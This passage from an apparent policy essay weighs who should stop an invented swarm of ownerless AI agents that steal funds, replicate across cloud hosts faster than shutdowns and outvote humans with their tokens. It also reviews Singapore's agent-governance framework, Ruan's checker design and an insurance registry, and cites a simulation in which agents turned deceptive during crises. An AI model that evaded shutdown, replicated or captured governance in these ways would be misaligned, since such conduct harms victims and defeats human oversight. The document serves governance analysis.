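If nobody acts for a full day, the losses reach $72 million. Suppose North and Harbor confirm the complaints and switch off their 320 machines, while Delta, which is based abroad, ignores every message. If each remaining agent can start one copy a day elsewhere, the 80 agents will become 160 after one day and 320 after two, and will pass the original 400 during the third. Shutting down 80% of the agents would have delayed their growth by a little over two days. The remaining agents would then have reached level 3 of Qu and colleagues' ladder, where copying outpaces shutdowns.

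Freezing the agents' money at the same time would slow the copying, because the agents have to rent new machines. Issuers can freeze only digital dollars, though, so agents holding ether could keep renting them.

### What each view would permit

If authority belongs to the community, the token holders should decide, and anyone who acts before they vote has to hope they will approve. Suppose the agents hold 30% of all tokens and vote with all of them, while the owners of only 10% of the other tokens vote. Those owners cast 7% of all tokens, so the agents have 81% of the vote, enough to meet even the 80% threshold in Ackerman's plan for emergency powers. Excluding the agents' tokens would help, but the remaining voters may profit from the thefts, and the victims still have no vote.

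A defender of fixed rules would object to anyone rewriting the agents' code or taking over their wallets, but would accept actions that existing rules allow. Victims can cancel permissions they have given, North can end a rental if its contract says so, and an issuer can use a power to freeze that its terms reserve. The view fails if Delta's contract does not let North end the rental, because the victims never signed that contract.

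The case for letting operators act is strongest on the first day, when each hour of delay costs strangers $3 million and switching off a machine does much less harm. The providers should suspend the machines without wiping them, because a sealed chip may hold the only copy of a key, and losing that key could trap the stolen money permanently. But this approach offers no remedy for Delta's refusal, and it leaves North to judge whether a complaint is real or comes from a trader who wants competing agents shut down.

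Supporters of councils would let a body with a prior mandate act quickly, but nobody created such a body for these agents. If the agents keep coins on a network like Arbitrum, that network's council could seize the coins, though it has no power over the machines. A council formed during the thefts would have no prior mandate and would only give a title to people who were already acting.

A court can hear the victims and could order Delta to stop, if it can reach Delta. It could also appoint a receiver, a person who takes charge of disputed property, to do some of the missing owner's work. But Binance needed about three weeks to get its freezing order, and these victims may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

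The most defensible arrangement would give authority to different parties as the crisis went on. Automatic limits would apply in the first minutes. For the next few days, hosts would suspend the agents and issuers would freeze their money. A court would then decide who gets the money and whether anyone may restart the agents. Token holders could speak for their own investment, but they shouldn't be able to vote for the thefts to continue.

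### Singapore's framework for companies that use agents

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 as guidance for organizations that deploy agents, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The expanded version that IMDA published in May asks these organizations to link each agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and to keep a central list. People should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

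IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when its supervisor is unavailable. It also recommends pausing an agent after a serious alert until a person can review it, and terminating it after a catastrophic failure. Denial isn't always safe, since an agent that has sold one investment and can't buy its replacement may leave its user exposed. But for payments to strangers, denial is usually better than letting an unsupervised agent continue.

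One of IMDA's case studies shows how to enforce such limits. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, the human resources director gives a payroll agent permission for a single pay cycle, with a cap on the total transfer. A sealed chip blocks anything outside those terms. Builders of ownerless agents instead use this kind of chip to keep people out. A similar cap could have limited the losses in the invented case where nobody was awake.

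The framework is weaker when a supervisor refuses to act. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organizations remain legally accountable for their agents, so victims would have to rely on ordinary law. The 400 agents have no deploying organization to follow the guidance. Letting one agent supervise another also helps only if a person is in charge of the supervising agent.

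Singapore's government is still working on these questions. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. In November, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, had told parliament that the government was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and international partners.

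### A separation of powers for agents

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to letting an agent plan its work, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan proposes dividing these tasks among three branches. Smart contracts would set a mission's limits, agents would do the work on sealed machines, and independent checkers would review it. The checkers could refer a problem to a "Judicial DAO" before anyone releases a result or takes an irreversible action.

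Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of the agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. This is a good reason not to let agents grade themselves, but it doesn't show that a DAO would judge them well.

Because the check comes before an irreversible action, the safest design would make the action wait if the Judicial DAO were missing. That would protect strangers from a new payment but would not stop harm already under way. Judges who refuse to find fault are harder to deal with. Ruan's system can punish an agent by taking its deposit and cutting off its payments, but if its own judges refuse, victims would need help from outside. Agents that could buy influence over the Judicial DAO might also arrange the refusal.

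Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token the design uses. Ruan acknowledges that the design needs more theory on when participants would accept a DAO's decisions. Even a good theory would cover only participants. The strangers in the invented case never joined, and the agents' makers could avoid the system by using another blockchain.

### A registry with mandatory insurance

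*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a global registry that would sort agents into four levels of risk. Governments, developers, auditors, civil society groups and users would vote on its rules through DAOs, and experts' votes could count for more in their own fields. This would give outsiders a better chance of a say than a vote limited to an agent's investors.

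ETHOS depends least on a particular overseer being available. If outside data showed a serious breach, smart contracts could automatically freeze an agent's deployment or revoke its developer's credentials. The developer could refuse to cooperate, but that would not matter if the host obeyed the freeze. However, the system needs accurate data and hosts that check the registry. Someone who fed it false reports could freeze a harmless agent, and losing credentials would mean little to an anonymous team that had already left.

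Mandatory insurance could pay victims even if nobody found the makers. An insurer would also have a financial reason to demand spending limits and a working off switch before covering an agent. But a policy can lapse when the owner stops paying, which is when an agent is most likely to lack supervision. A deposit paid in advance would not lapse, but it could run out. At $50,000 a minute, a $1 million deposit would cover only 20 minutes of the thefts.

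Chaffer and colleagues also propose limited-liability legal entities for AI. Qu and colleagues warn that full legal personhood could let people shift the blame for harm onto an agent with little money. They would allow the agent's funds to be seized, and would keep some liability for people who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it. Victims could then pursue those people, perhaps including the larger token holders, when the makers were missing.

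Anonymous makers can avoid all three arrangements unless someone else enforces them. Governments could require hosts and issuers to refuse any agent that lacks a named overseer or a deposit. Qu and colleagues argue that centralized controls would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not eliminate them, because agents can spread across providers and countries. A provider like Delta could still rent to the agents that remain.
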